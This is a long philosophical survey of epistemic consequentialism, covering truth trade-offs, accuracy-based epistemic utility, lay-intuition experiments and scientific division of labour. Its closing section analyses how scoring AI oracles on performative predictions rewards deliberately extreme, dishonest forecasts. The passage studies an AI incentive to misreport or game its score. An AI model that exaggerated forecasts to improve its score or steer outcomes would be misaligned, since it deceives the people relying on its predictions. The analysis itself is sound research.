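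Pritchard accepts that understanding is distinct from knowledge, and he connects its value with achievement. A visitor to Chicago who asks a stranger the way to the Sears Tower can come to know the route with little effort or skill of her own, and the credit belongs mostly to the stranger. Pritchard still defends truth as the fundamental epistemic good. These views are consistent if the value of an achievement isn't an epistemic value, just as the beauty of a proof doesn't make it more valid.

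### How to weigh several goods

Pluralists hold that several epistemic goods are fundamental. Besides truth, Kvanvig lists having a theory that fits the observations, making sense of the course of one's experience, and inquiring responsibly. Brent Madison adds justification, arguing from a new version of the evil-demon case. Pluralism fits more of our judgments than veritism does, but pluralists have to explain how to compare the goods when they conflict.

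Levi's theory of acceptance, which values informativeness as well as truth, is the clearest model of such a comparison. The two goods conflict because a more informative claim generally carries a greater risk of error. If you accept only that Ann will either win or not, you are certain to be right, but your belief is uninformative.

An invented example shows how this works. Three candidates are running, and the evidence gives Ann a 60% chance of winning, Bob 30% and Cal 10%. Let an answer earn 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, plus b times the share of the candidates it rules out. The number b says how much informativeness matters. The expected value of accepting an answer is then

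(chance that it is true) + b × (share of candidates ruled out).

| Answer accepted | Chance of truth | Share ruled out | b = 0.15 | b = 0.6 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann will win | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | **1.40** |
| Ann or Bob will win | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.95 | **1.10** | 1.30 |
| Ann, Bob or Cal will win | 1.0 | 0 | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Someone who cares little about informativeness should accept only the empty answer. At b = 0.6 she should accept that Ann or Bob will win, and at b = 1.2 that Ann will win, although this is the least probable of the three answers. Any true answer still scores higher than any false one at b = 1.2, because the least informative true answer scores 1 and the most informative false one scores 0.8.

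If a veritist treats informativeness as just more truth, as Treanor's remarks suggest, she would count the bonus only when the answer is true. At b = 1.2, "Ann" would then be worth 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 and "Ann or Bob" 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so she should accept the more cautious answer. Treating informativeness as a separate good is therefore not just another way of describing a concern for truth.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi described a family of functions that balance his two goods differently, and he regarded all of them as permissible. Two scientists with the same evidence could therefore accept different answers without either making a mistake.

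Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, defend a similar freedom in judging which scientific ideas to pursue. Competent scientists compare the likely benefits of each idea, such as explanatory power and coherence, usually without putting numbers on them. They check these comparisons against their verdicts on other cases, especially standard ones. This is sensible advice about what to work on, since it helps if different people try different things. It is harder to accept as a theory of what to believe, because whether a belief is justified would depend partly on the believer's taste for bold answers. Veritists face a smaller version of this problem when they weigh truth against error.

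### Does the choice of goods stop the trade-offs?

Changing the weights changes which trades produce a net gain. The scientist who converted lost 3.2 on the question of God's existence and gained 4 for each error she corrected. If that question mattered ten times as much as any question in her research, she would lose 32 and would have to correct nine errors, instead of one, for a net gain. As with Berker's longer paradoxes, this only raises the number of truths needed, and a research career can easily provide nine. Adding understanding to the list of epistemic goods may even strengthen the case for conversion, since her research would give her a lot of it.

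A more promising addition is respect for the evidence. An epistemic utility function is thin if it measures only accuracy, and thick if it also measures things like whether a credence fits the evidence. The accuracy-first programme uses thin functions.

Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, argues that thin functions give the wrong results in everyday cases as well as in the imp cases. He is criticising the version of epistemic utility theory that ranks credences by how accurate you can expect them to be if you adopt them. In his example, a student called Sony has to take a mathematics course and will do well only if he gets through some very unpleasant preparation. When he is highly confident that something will go badly, he can't make himself prepare for it. Sony's record suggests a 50% chance that this will happen again.

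Sony's credence that he will do badly should apparently be 0.5, with a penalty of 0.25. But if he became certain of it now, he would almost surely skip the preparation. If that raised his chance of doing badly to 95%, the expected penalty for certainty would be only 0.05. So according to the theory, he should be certain that he will do badly, and nearly certain of whatever would follow, such as his parents' frustration. The example assumes that a moderate credence today wouldn't protect him from despair tomorrow. Sony's evidence seems to support 0.5, whereas it was unclear what the evidence supported for Greaves's Bob when he was about to jump the chasm.

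Pettigrew had explained away the intuition about Emily by suggesting that "follow the evidence" is an excellent rule of thumb that fails only in bizarre situations. Marxen replies that situations like Sony's are common. For example, someone who became certain that she would never use her new toothbrush again would throw it away, and so turn out to be right. Joyce has proposed that a more accurate set of credences should count against yours only if it would still look best once you had adopted it. This rules out Emily's bribe, because if she took it, she would judge it better to believe in the child on the grass as well. It doesn't rule out Sony's certainty, which he would find well supported once he had it.

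In Marxen's second example about accuracy over time, a physicist named Tamara receives strong evidence from the police that her son has committed a terrible crime. If she believes it, she will fall into despair, miss a grant deadline and leave a huge range of research questions unanswered. Accuracy-first theories normally assess only her present credences, which implies that she should believe the police. Marxen argues that if accuracy is something to acquire, there is no reason to ignore the accuracy she would acquire later. Tamara's case has the same structure as Firth's but does not require a religious funding body.

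Thick functions prevent some of these trade-offs. With ten children in the summerhouse, Emily's expected penalty was 2.5 for trusting her eyes and 1 for denying that the child on the grass was there. A fixed penalty of 5 for going against the evidence raises the penalty for denial to 6, so she should trust her eyes. But with n children in the summerhouse, the expected penalty for trusting her eyes is n/4, which is more than 6 when there are 25 children, so she should again deny that the child is there. To prevent every such trade-off, the fixed penalty has to be larger than any possible gain in accuracy.

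Greaves objects that this assumes what the theory was supposed to explain, namely why people should follow their evidence. If following the evidence is already part of what makes credences good, the only explanation left is that people should follow it because doing so is good. A pluralist who never hoped to explain the duty can tolerate this. But if the penalty outweighs everything else, her verdicts in these cases come from the requirement to follow the evidence, and an evidentialist can reach them without assigning any values.

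Even an enormous penalty may not be enough if fitting the evidence is a good to promote. Marxen points out that Tamara could ignore her evidence once and then spend her career forming credences that fit the evidence from her experiments. Sony could also satisfy the requirement by becoming certain that he will do badly, since that certainty would give him excellent new evidence that he will. Marxen concludes that the problem is the idea that rational belief aims to *acquire* something, whether accuracy or a fit with the evidence.

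A defender of thick functions could avoid both results by penalising only present violations and by comparing Sony's new credence with the evidence he had before he adopted it. These changes give the verdicts most people want, but they make the theory's verdicts depend on whether a credence was a proper response to the evidence, and Berker had already argued that justification depends on this.

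## Could the trade-offs be acceptable after all?

Adding to the list of epistemic goods doesn't reliably rule out the trade-offs, so some consequentialists accept them. Utilitarians often respond to the surgeon case in the same way. They agree that the killing seems monstrous, then try to explain that reaction away.

Pettigrew defends this view in his chapter of *Epistemic Consequentialism* (2018), edited by Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn. He grants that the verdicts are unintuitive and offers an error theory, an explanation of why a mistaken judgment seems right. As Roth (2026) summarises it in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, we judge beliefs by the evidence, the rule of thumb already blamed for the intuition about Emily, and this rule goes wrong when a false belief would bring enough true ones.

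Forming a belief hardly ever changes whether that belief, or any other, is true, so someone who wants to be accurate can usually do no better than follow her evidence. After a lifetime of doing this, she will look only at the evidence even when a belief has large effects, and the grant-seeking scientist will seem to her to be making a mistake.

Pettigrew also has a positive argument, which according to Sylvan's *Critical Notice of Epistemic Consequentialism* is that rationality has normative significance, meaning that it matters whether we are rational, only if it allows trade-offs. Presumably, he thinks rationality matters because accuracy does, so we would have no reason to follow a rule that kept us from becoming more accurate. Sylvan starts from the same worry but reaches the opposite conclusion, that rationality matters because it is a way of respecting truth.

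Roth tests the error theory with an example in which your friend Artie has committed a murder. All the evidence points to him, but you don't believe he did it, and you know that you don't. You therefore have excellent evidence for the proposition "Artie is the murderer and I don't believe it". If we judged beliefs by the evidence alone, believing this should seem fine, but it seems terrible. Pettigrew could answer that we use a subtler rule of thumb and consider whether the evidence would still support a belief once we held it. But that rule already includes one effect of believing, so its failure in the grant case can't be explained just by saying that it leaves effects out.

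A bigger problem is that both sides can accept the explanation from habit. An evidentialist can agree that people habitually judge beliefs by the evidence, and add that they are right to. Pettigrew might compare the intuition to an optical illusion, which also persists after you know about it. But you can check an illusion by measuring the lines, whereas the only way to check this intuition is against the claim that accuracy is all that matters, which the trade-off cases were supposed to test.

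### Do people without philosophical training agree?

Andow suspected that only philosophers might object to such beliefs, since nobody dies in these cases and sacrificing a truth is unlike sacrificing an innocent person. In *Do non-philosophers think epistemic consequentialism is counterintuitive?*, Andow (2016) therefore asked 80 people in the UK about a researcher called Sarah, who is on course to be wrong about all five of her key claims but could get four of them right by making a change. Each participant read one of four versions. In one, Sarah switches to different equipment and remains wrong about the fifth claim. In the other three, she makes an assumption about the fifth claim that is false, true, or something she has no evidence about either way. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the change was "okay".

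In a second experiment, with 60 people, Sarah starts out right about one claim and wrong about four. The change makes her right about the four, but in two of the three versions she loses the true belief she started with.

| Sarah's change | First experiment: median (mean) | Second experiment: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Different equipment | 71 (68) | 84.5 (72) |
| False assumption | 18.5 (27) | 21 (32) |
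| True assumption | 32 (41) | Not used |
| Assumption without evidence | 35.5 (39) | 20 (25) |

In both experiments the new equipment scored significantly higher than every assumption, and the assumptions didn't differ significantly from one another. Andow wonders whether the participants could still be veritists who think a false belief is more than five times as bad as a true one is good. But no choice of R and W can favour the equipment over a false assumption, at least if Sarah believes her results, because both leave her with four truths and one error, worth 4R − W. In the second experiment she starts with R − 4W, so either change gains her 3R + 3W, and a larger W makes both changes more attractive.

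But participants may have doubted the story. An assumption made without evidence rarely ensures four correct results, and they may have thought Sarah couldn't know it would. Andow adds that the samples were small and that the word "okay" might have prompted moral judgments, though he thinks this unlikely.

Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke (2017), in *Lay intuitions about epistemic normativity*, noticed another gap. The earlier experiments varied Sarah's method but hardly varied her results, so they couldn't show whether results matter to people. The new stories were about a man called Sam, who is doing things like classifying plants or estimating how many marbles in a jar are blue. He either has evidence or doesn't, and he ends up either right or wrong. In one experiment, 172 people rated whether his guess or hypothesis was justified, and in another, 175 people rated his belief. These are the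 mean ratings out of 100, averaged over the four stories in each experiment:

| Sam's situation | Guess or hypothesis | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence, ends up wrong | 16 | 26 |
| No evidence, ends up right | 63 | 42 |
| Evidence, ends up wrong | 37 | 41 |
| Evidence, ends up right | 83 | 84 |

Roberts and colleagues conclude that both evidence and consequences affect ordinary judgments, which is awkward for consequentialists and for their strictest opponents. But Sam's good result is that he correctly answers the questions he was asking. He doesn't accept a falsehood about one thing to learn about others. The ratings show that people give credit for being right, but not whether they would approve of such a trade.

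Andow's results give some support to the view that the intuition isn't a product of philosophical training, but data like these can't show that it is correct. Pettigrew's error theory and evidentialism both predict that people will object to Sarah's assumptions. An experiment would favour the error theory only if it showed that people object out of a habit that gives the wrong verdict here, for instance because they overlook the gains.

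### Is there any reason to take the grant?

Sharadin thinks that opponents of trade-offs haven't stated their objection properly, and presents a dilemma about the separateness of propositions. If Berker models it on the separateness of persons, it should permit some trade-offs, because the philosophers who care most about the separateness of persons permit some. John Rawls, for example, would have a society make its richest members less rich than they could be if this helps the poorest. Otherwise, Berker has to explain what the separateness of propositions means. He can't say it means that trade-offs are never allowed, since that is what he set out to prove.

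Berker can reply that he rests his case on examples and uses the phrase only to sum them up. Sharadin therefore turns to the examples and adds an inept scientist, who is like the original one except that her grant would lead to only a few trivial truths. Neither scientist would be justified in believing in God, but Sharadin finds the inept scientist's belief less reasonable. If the inept scientist has less reason to believe, the original scientist must have some reason. On Berker's view, however, the grant gives the original scientist no reason to believe.

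The argument follows one by Mark Schroeder. In his example, you see Tom Grabit leave the library with a book under his shirt, and then learn that he has an identical twin. You still have some reason to think Tom is the thief, though you may feel that you have none, because you would have even less reason if there were a third identical brother.

Each extra brother makes it less likely that the thief was Tom, but the value of the grant makes no difference to how likely it is that God exists. Sharadin's comparison also seems to prove too much. If the organisation paid its converts, converting for a million pounds would seem more reasonable than converting for ten pounds, and nobody would conclude that money is an epistemic reason. People who rank the two scientists may be thinking about whether it is worth *getting* oneself to believe, whereas Sharadin needs them to be comparing the beliefs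 themselves.

### Counting only the belief's own prospects

Roth agrees that consequences matter to what we should believe, but he thinks only some of them do. His view, counterfactualism, is that you should believe what it would be best to believe. If truth makes a belief good, this means you should believe what would be true if you believed it.

Suppose a nervous speaker will finish on time if and only if he doesn't believe that he will. He doesn't believe it, so he will finish on time, and his past talks are good evidence of this. If people should believe whatever is true, or whatever their evidence supports, then he should believe that he will finish on time. But if he did, he would be wrong. Roth thinks this violates a principle that moral philosophers apply to actions: whether you should do something can't depend on whether you do it, because a permission that disappeared as soon as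 you used it wouldn't be a real permission.

Roth adds a principle to exclude the trade-offs. Under this principle, which he calls Local Value, causing other good beliefs doesn't make a belief any better. In his example, he is putting presents into numbered boxes, and the first plainly contains mud. If you believe that it contains a good present, he will put the good presents in the even-numbered boxes, and you will be right about all the other boxes. Under Local Value, you still shouldn't believe that the first box contains a good present, because it would contain mud whatever you believed. For the same reason, Emily should believe that there is a child on the grass.

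Roth also uses the boxes example to argue against Konek and Levinstein, who reject such bribes because beliefs are supposed to fit the world. Suppose the bribe instead requires you to *want* the mud, and in return you will know which other boxes to want. Desires aren't supposed to fit the world, so Konek and Levinstein would have to accept this bribe. Roth thinks it is just as bad as the bribe involving belief, and wants a single explanation of what is wrong with both.

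Roth's own view has problems. Suppose a climber will make a leap only if she believes she can. On his view, she may believe either that she will succeed or that she will fail. If truth is all that counts, Jane, the chess master, may likewise believe either that she will recover or that she won't, which Berker thought absurd. Roth could avoid this by making the value of a belief depend on Jane's evidence as well, because she doesn't know that confidence helps. Local Value also needs an independent defence. Roth supports it mainly by what it lets him conclude about bribes, so Berker's old complaint about ad hoc restrictions applies to it.

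### Right belief and rational belief

Dunn wrote that nobody had defended the simple veritist theory, but Daniel Singer's book *Right Belief and True Belief* (2023) comes close to doing so. According to *Daniel J Singer's Right Belief and True Belief* (Pettigrew 2024), Singer holds that a belief is right if no available alternative would give the believer a better overall balance of true over false beliefs, now and in the future.

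Suppose there is plainly a mug of tea in front of you, and a fairy will make nearly all your other beliefs true if you deny it's there and nearly all of them false if you don't. Singer says believing in the tea is correct, because the tea is there, but denying it is right. He doesn't call the denial rational or justified, because he takes those words, like "praiseworthy", to evaluate the believer, while "right" evaluates the belief. He thinks the usual objections are persuasive because it would be absurd to call the denial rational.

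Singer also argues that we already accept some trade-offs. We teach Newton's physics to a seven-year-old who likes spaceships, although it is strictly false, because it will help her understand Einstein later. The trade is sensible, but the teacher makes it, and choosing what to teach is an action, so the example doesn't show that the child should believe Newton's theory *because* it will help her later. Her teacher's testimony is a better reason for her to believe it.

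He also has his own error theory. True beliefs usually lead to more true beliefs, so we assume that a belief is right if it is true, and we apply that assumption to the fairy case. This explains judgments about justification less well than Pettigrew's version does, because the scientist's belief would still seem unjustified even if God did exist and the belief were therefore true. Andow's participants also didn't rate the true assumption significantly higher than the false one, although with about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

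Finally, Singer borrows the moral philosopher Peter Railton's idea that a correct theory of what is right may be a poor guide to follow. People who calculated the effects of each belief would waste time and make mistakes, so they would usually gain more truth from good habits. Julia Driver suggests a similar reply to the trade-offs. Sylvan doubts that this reply carries over from ethics, where it draws on the familiar observation that people who pursue only pleasure tend not to find it. The reply also helps little with the scientist's case, since she has already seen, without much calculation, that converting would gain her more truth than it lost.

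Pettigrew raises a related doubt. When someone knows all the details of her situation, the right belief and the rational belief seem to coincide, and the scientist does know what the grant would bring. So if converting is right, it should also be rational, which is the verdict Singer wanted to avoid. Singer denies that the two coincide. He thinks we call beliefs rational or irrational as part of a social practice of praise and blame, which encourages people to form beliefs in ways that lead to truth. Pettigrew wonders why this would work unless people took the praise to mean that they had done something genuinely good.

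In *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, Wrenn separates the two evaluations differently. The scientist's belief is good in one way, because it helps her research, and bad in another, because it came from an unreliable process. A malevolent act that happens to benefit everyone is similarly both good and bad. As in reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends only on how it was formed, so Jane's belief is unjustified if it came from wishful thinking, however likely it is to be true.

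Wrenn also answers a harder version of Berker's case about primes. Whenever Debbie wonders whether a number is prime, she concludes that it isn't, and also forms 99 true beliefs that other numbers aren't prime. At least 99% of all the beliefs she forms this way are true, even if she asks only about primes. Wrenn would count only her answers to the questions she asks, and would also require that no better method be available to her. Her belief that 11 isn't prime is therefore unjustified if she can test a number by dividing it, but if she can't, Wrenn is willing to call it justified, which will not satisfy Berker.

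### Is it still the same "ought"?

Critics can say that Singer has changed the subject. A student who hears Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is infinite, may object that she wanted to know whether there is good reason to think God exists, not whether believing it would benefit her. The grant case is a similar wager, with truths as the reward. Singer can point out that truths, unlike heaven, are an epistemic reward. But the scientist's discoveries have no more bearing on whether God exists than the promise of heaven does.

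Wrenn adds that the scientist can't simply decide to believe in God because it would help her research, so telling her to may be pointless. This isn't decisive by itself, because people can't choose to believe what their evidence supports either, and evidentialists still judge beliefs by whether the evidence supports them. The scientist could also bring herself to believe indirectly, by going to religious services.

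But she would then be choosing a course of action, and even Piller accepts trade-offs between truths in choosing actions. Berker need not disagree with a consequentialist who says only that she should go to the services. Singer also claims that the belief she ends up with is right, but it is hard to see what this adds to saying that the belief was worth acquiring.

Andersen and Kappel distinguish evaluating the support for a belief from evaluating its outcome, and argue that the trade-offs raise a neglected question about how we should inquire. The trade-offs are much easier to accept when we are choosing how to inquire. Wrenn cites research by Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein on rules of thumb that ignore relevant information but can be faster and more reliable than using all of it. Someone who adopts such a rule knows it will sometimes mislead her, but she adopts it because she expects to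 be right more often.

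## May one person's accuracy be sacrificed for what a group learns?

Someone who adopts a good rule of thumb gains the extra truths herself. Most consequentialist theories of belief, including Singer's, count only the believer's own truths. If other people's truths count too, the grant-seeking scientist has a much stronger case for converting, since everyone who reads her work would learn from it. Counting them could also justify one person being wrong all her life so that others can be right, even if she gets nothing in return.

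This makes the trade-offs more like the case of the surgeon, because a person, unlike a proposition, can object when others benefit by leaving them in error.

### Dividing the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a turning point in eighteenth-century chemistry. Most chemists had believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and Antoine Lavoisier was arguing for a rival theory based on oxygen. Suppose an experiment lowers the support for phlogiston from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises the support for Lavoisier's theory from 0.49 to 0.51. If all chemists follow the evidence, they all change sides as soon as they hear the news, and nobody is left working on a theory that is almost as likely to be true. Someone in charge of the whole community would prefer some chemists to switch more slowly.

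Kitcher distinguishes what a scientist wants to achieve herself from what she wants her community to achieve. Suppose two research programmes address the same problem, and at most one can succeed. Programme 1 has a 0.60 chance of success and programme 2 has a 0.20 chance. A newcomer would raise programme 1's chance to 0.61 by joining it, or programme 2's chance to 0.30 by joining that one instead.

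| Newcomer's choice | Chance that her programme succeeds | Chance that one of the two succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 + 0.20 = 0.81 |
| Programme 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 |

If she wants to be on the programme more likely to succeed, she will join programme 1. But the group would gain much more if she joined programme 2, because the group's gain depends on how much she raises a programme's chance of success rather than on how high that chance is.

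Kitcher argues that less noble motives can solve the problem. In his example, forty chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule, and can use either X-ray photographs or guesswork with toy models. Suppose a method's chance of success with n chemists is p(1 − e^(−0.3n)), one of the forms Kitcher considers, where p is the highest chance the method could have with any number of workers, say 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. If all forty chemists choose X-rays, they have a 60% chance of finding the structure. The best division is 21 on X-rays and 19 on models, which gives them an 89.8% chance.

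Now suppose each chemist cares only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. A chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so a less crowded method can offer a better chance of winning. With 27 chemists using X-rays and 13 using models, nobody can improve their chances by switching. The community's chance of success is then 89.4%, almost as high as under the best division.

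This doesn't work when a method makes progress only once many people use it, because a single chemist then gains nothing by switching to it. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can bring her graduate students along might solve this problem. He also admits that real scientists have only a rough idea of the chances.

Miriam Solomon made a similar argument from history in 1992. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that biases and a reluctance to give up old beliefs helped geologists discover plate tectonics, because this spread their research over more than one theory. Kitcher mentions Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. Such cases show that bias can help a science, but not that it usually does. Presumably the same reluctance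 also kept many geologists from taking drift seriously. Scientists can also divide the work without misjudging the evidence, as Kitcher's prize-seekers do.

### Can scientists share too much?

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied scientists who learn the chances from one another. For example, doctors might choose between an old drug, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. The new drug is in fact better. Each doctor starts with a random credence that it is better, and prescribes it if her credence is above 0.5. In each round she treats 1,000 patients, then conditionalizes on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce useful evidence, so if all the doctors give it up, they stop learning.

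Zollman compared several networks. In a complete network, every doctor sees everyone's results. In a cycle, the doctors form a ring and each sees only the results of her two neighbours. The complete network reached agreement faster, but the cycle was more likely to settle on the better drug.

This happens because trials of the new drug can be unlucky. With 1,000 patients, the drug will work for fewer than 500 of them about 46% of the time, and each such result counts against it. In a complete network, a run of these results reaches every doctor at once and can lead them all to abandon the drug. Only a few doctors see the run in a cycle. The others keep prescribing the new drug, and their results can eventually lead their colleagues to take it up again. This doesn't contradict the theorems on free evidence, which concern a single person and don't account for how what she learns might stop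 other people's experiments.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the cycle has an advantage only under narrow conditions. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting. With ten doctors each treating 1,000 patients per round, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%, where only about 5% of the batches are misleading. The advantage was larger with smaller batches and in smaller communities. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1%, the cycle found the better drug in all of the simulations and the complete network in 99.12% of them. However, the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network.

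Limiting communication helps when a few people with little data are comparing nearly equal options. But Rosenstock and colleagues note that it is odd to recommend sharing less data when data are scarce. They prefer to have some scientists keep testing both options, or to require more data before anyone rejects a theory. These remedies also prevent a hasty consensus, while letting everyone use all the results.

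More recent work supports this more limited conclusion. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare reduced communication with four other influences, such as community size and the strength of people's initial beliefs. They find that reducing communication is only one way to make a group more accurate, and that gains in accuracy often take a lot of resources. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that a variety of approaches helps only with difficult problems, and that many ways of preserving that variety delay agreement or risk polarising the community. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better with less information about one another. Researchers are still studying how sharing affects accuracy. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), for example,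 studies ideal reasoners who tell each other the truth but mostly meet people like themselves.

Nobody in Zollman's original model believes anything against the evidence. A doctor in the cycle has less evidence than she could have had, but she responds to it correctly. She gives up the chance of being right sooner, but she is more likely to be right in the end, so her accuracy is not really sacrificed for the group's.

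### Investigating a theory and believing it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between "methodological" consequentialism, which evaluates practices and other ways of inquiring, and "doxastic" consequentialism, which evaluates beliefs. Goldman's work on legal systems is methodological. He argued that civil-law systems, which rely on trained judges and exclude less evidence, produce more accurate verdicts than common-law systems with lay juries. Some juries will be right where a judge would have been wrong, but that is hardly an objection to choosing the system that is more accurate overall. Similarly, few people would object if a funding agency paid a geologist to investigate a theory that is probably false, since she can do the work without believing the theory.

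Kitcher considers the suggestion that a community needs to divide only its work, not its beliefs. He replies that a scientist who wants true beliefs for herself has reason to work on the better-supported theory as well as believe it, because working on a false theory is likely to produce more falsehoods. Only as a member of a community does she have reason to work on the weaker theory. This explains why dividing the work may require her to care about what others learn, but it doesn't show that she has to believe the weaker theory. Yet Kitcher also says that scientists should agree in advance that some of them may have to "pursue (or even believe)" an inferior theory.

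Suppose a geologist in the 1930s has evidence that makes continental drift only 10% likely, but she can't spend twenty years working on it unless she is convinced it is real. Her colleagues may be glad of her conviction, and a consequentialist who counted everyone's truths might call her belief right. But this case is like the grant case, except that more people benefit. Although drift turned out to be real, an evidentialist would call her belief unjustified, and so would a reliabilist if it came from loyalty or ambition. Her colleagues can still have good reason not to talk her out of it.

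If they keep her convinced by hiding the evidence against drift, however, her belief might be justified, like that of the traveller with the misprinted timetable. She would have a serious complaint, but it would be a moral complaint about how they had treated her.

Scientists also probably don't need to believe the theories they work on. Gélineau uses L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as true for certain purposes. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent without believing it, and a geologist could likewise accept continental drift when planning her fieldwork.

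*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) builds a similar separation into a simulation of the phlogiston debate. Each simulated chemist keeps track of what each theory predicts and, separately, how likely each theory is. The simplified phlogiston theory predicts that a substance loses mass when it burns, and the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass. When the evidence changes from a loss of mass to a gain, the chemists are uncertain for a while and then switch to the oxygen theory. In another experiment, half of the chemists observe only gas and half observe only mass. If they share only what they expect under each theory, the two groups end up favouring different theories, but if they also share how strongly they favour each theory, both groups come to favour the oxygen theory.

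Chemists like these could work out a theory's consequences while thinking it probably false. But in the simulation, they receive observations whichever theory they prefer, so the simulation doesn't show whether someone who doubts a theory would keep doing difficult experiments to test it. The geologist who needed to be convinced had trouble doing that.

### Norms that serve the community

So far, the benefit to the group has been a possible reason to break the usual norms of belief. In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard argue that this benefit is why we have those norms. They begin with Alexei, who has very good evidence that his wife is having an affair but would be much better off believing that she is faithful. As in Kelly's example of the film ending, he still ought to follow the evidence. So if norms of belief get their authority from being useful, that authority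 can't come from their usefulness to him.

Their explanation is that everyone depends on what other people tell them and can't check it all. If you and I form beliefs by the same rules, I can trust that you have drawn the conclusion I would have drawn from your evidence. Communities therefore teach these rules, criticise people who break them and stop trusting those people's testimony. The rules apply to Alexei whatever he wants, because others can hold him to them.

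In 2021, Michelle Dyke had already defended a social view on which a group's aims give its members reasons for belief. Critics asked why a group's aims should give a reason to a member who doesn't share them. Hannon and Woodard avoid this question by denying that a norm has to give a reason to everyone it applies to. The drawback is that a person may have no reason to follow the evidence even though they ought to.

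Gélineau objects that norms based on collective benefit would allow trade-offs that our norms forbid. In one example, researchers at a drug company are more likely to find a cure if they are confident of success, but they have strong evidence that they will fail. If the norms depended on the company's goal, the researchers ought to play down this evidence. Hannon and Woodard could reply that they are concerned with the reliability of testimony in a whole community, not with the goals of a company.

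Gélineau therefore adds a case about testimony itself. Shared beliefs about the cosmos unite a community, but these beliefs would not survive honest inquiry. Without them, many of the community's most reliable members would leave, and the testimony of those who remained would be worse overall. Rules that protect the cosmology therefore make testimony more reliable, so on Hannon and Woodard's theory the members ought to believe the cosmology. But it still seems unjustified. The trade-off is across persons as well as propositions, because some people hold false beliefs so that everyone can have more truths on other subjects.

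Hannon and Woodard do have a reason to reject most exceptions. They think the norms work best when people treat them as binding for their own sake, and if people ignored the evidence whenever this helped the group, nobody could rely on anyone's word. Gélineau replies that the members of this community are following shared rules that already protect the cosmology, so they aren't making exceptions. As with the Worse Fairy's offer, silly rules have the best results in this case.

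Hannon and Woodard could accept the verdict, since they think that we should judge norms by their usefulness and that asking which norms are true is a mistake. The cosmology would then be justified by that community's norms and unjustified by ours. This view is consistent, but it makes it hard to explain why the evidence against the cosmology seems to count against it for the community's members too.

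Gélineau also describes a biology teacher who rejects evolution despite knowing the evidence for it, but teaches it accurately and never shares his doubts. His students learn the truth and the community loses nothing, yet he doesn't believe what he should. Hannon and Woodard can say that a rule against ignoring evidence is generally useful and applies to him too. They have more difficulty with someone who has always lived alone on an island. She has never learned any shared rules and nobody holds her to them, but if she sees fresh footprints on the beach, she still seems to have a reason to believe that she has a visitor.

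## Does rewarding an AI for accurate predictions give it a reason to change the world?

Communities that depend on testimony praise people for being right, and developers often train AI systems similarly, by giving better scores to more accurate predictions. An AI that only answers questions, known as an oracle, can still affect the world through its published forecasts, although some researchers hope it would be safer than one that acts on its own. If a newspaper predicts that petrol will run out, for example, drivers may fill their tanks and cause the shortage. Computer scientists call it performative prediction when a forecast changes the chance of the event it predicts.

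Strictly proper scoring rules are meant to reward honesty, but the standard proofs assume that forecasts don't affect the outcomes they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy stating this assumption explicitly in 1956. Without it, a forecaster can improve its score by making the world easier to predict, as well as by predicting it more accurately.

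### When the honest forecast scores worst

Suppose an AI publishes a probability x that a new bus service will survive its first year. Good forecasts attract passengers, so the chance of survival is 0.2 + 0.6x. An honest forecast has to match the chance it creates, and only x = 0.5 does. The expected Brier penalty is

x² − 2x(0.2 + 0.6x) + (0.2 + 0.6x) = 0.2 + 0.2x − 0.2x².

| Forecast | Chance it creates | Expected penalty |
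|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. The best scores come from announcing that the service is certain to fail or certain to survive, although neither is true.

The expected penalty is still the squared gap between the forecast and the chance, plus a part that depends only on the chance. But the forecast now changes the chance, so it affects both parts. With a forecast of 0.5, the two parts are 0 and 0.25. With a forecast of 1, they are 0.04 and 0.16, so exaggerating lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.20 by making the outcome more predictable. Greaves's Bob, whose chance of clearing the chasm equals his confidence, had a similar reason to be certain.

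A training process that tries out forecasts and reinforces the ones that score well will push the AI towards extreme forecasts, even if the AI doesn't want anything.

The bus example is symmetrical, so the score doesn't favour survival over failure. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, it does favour one side. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run is then

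p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

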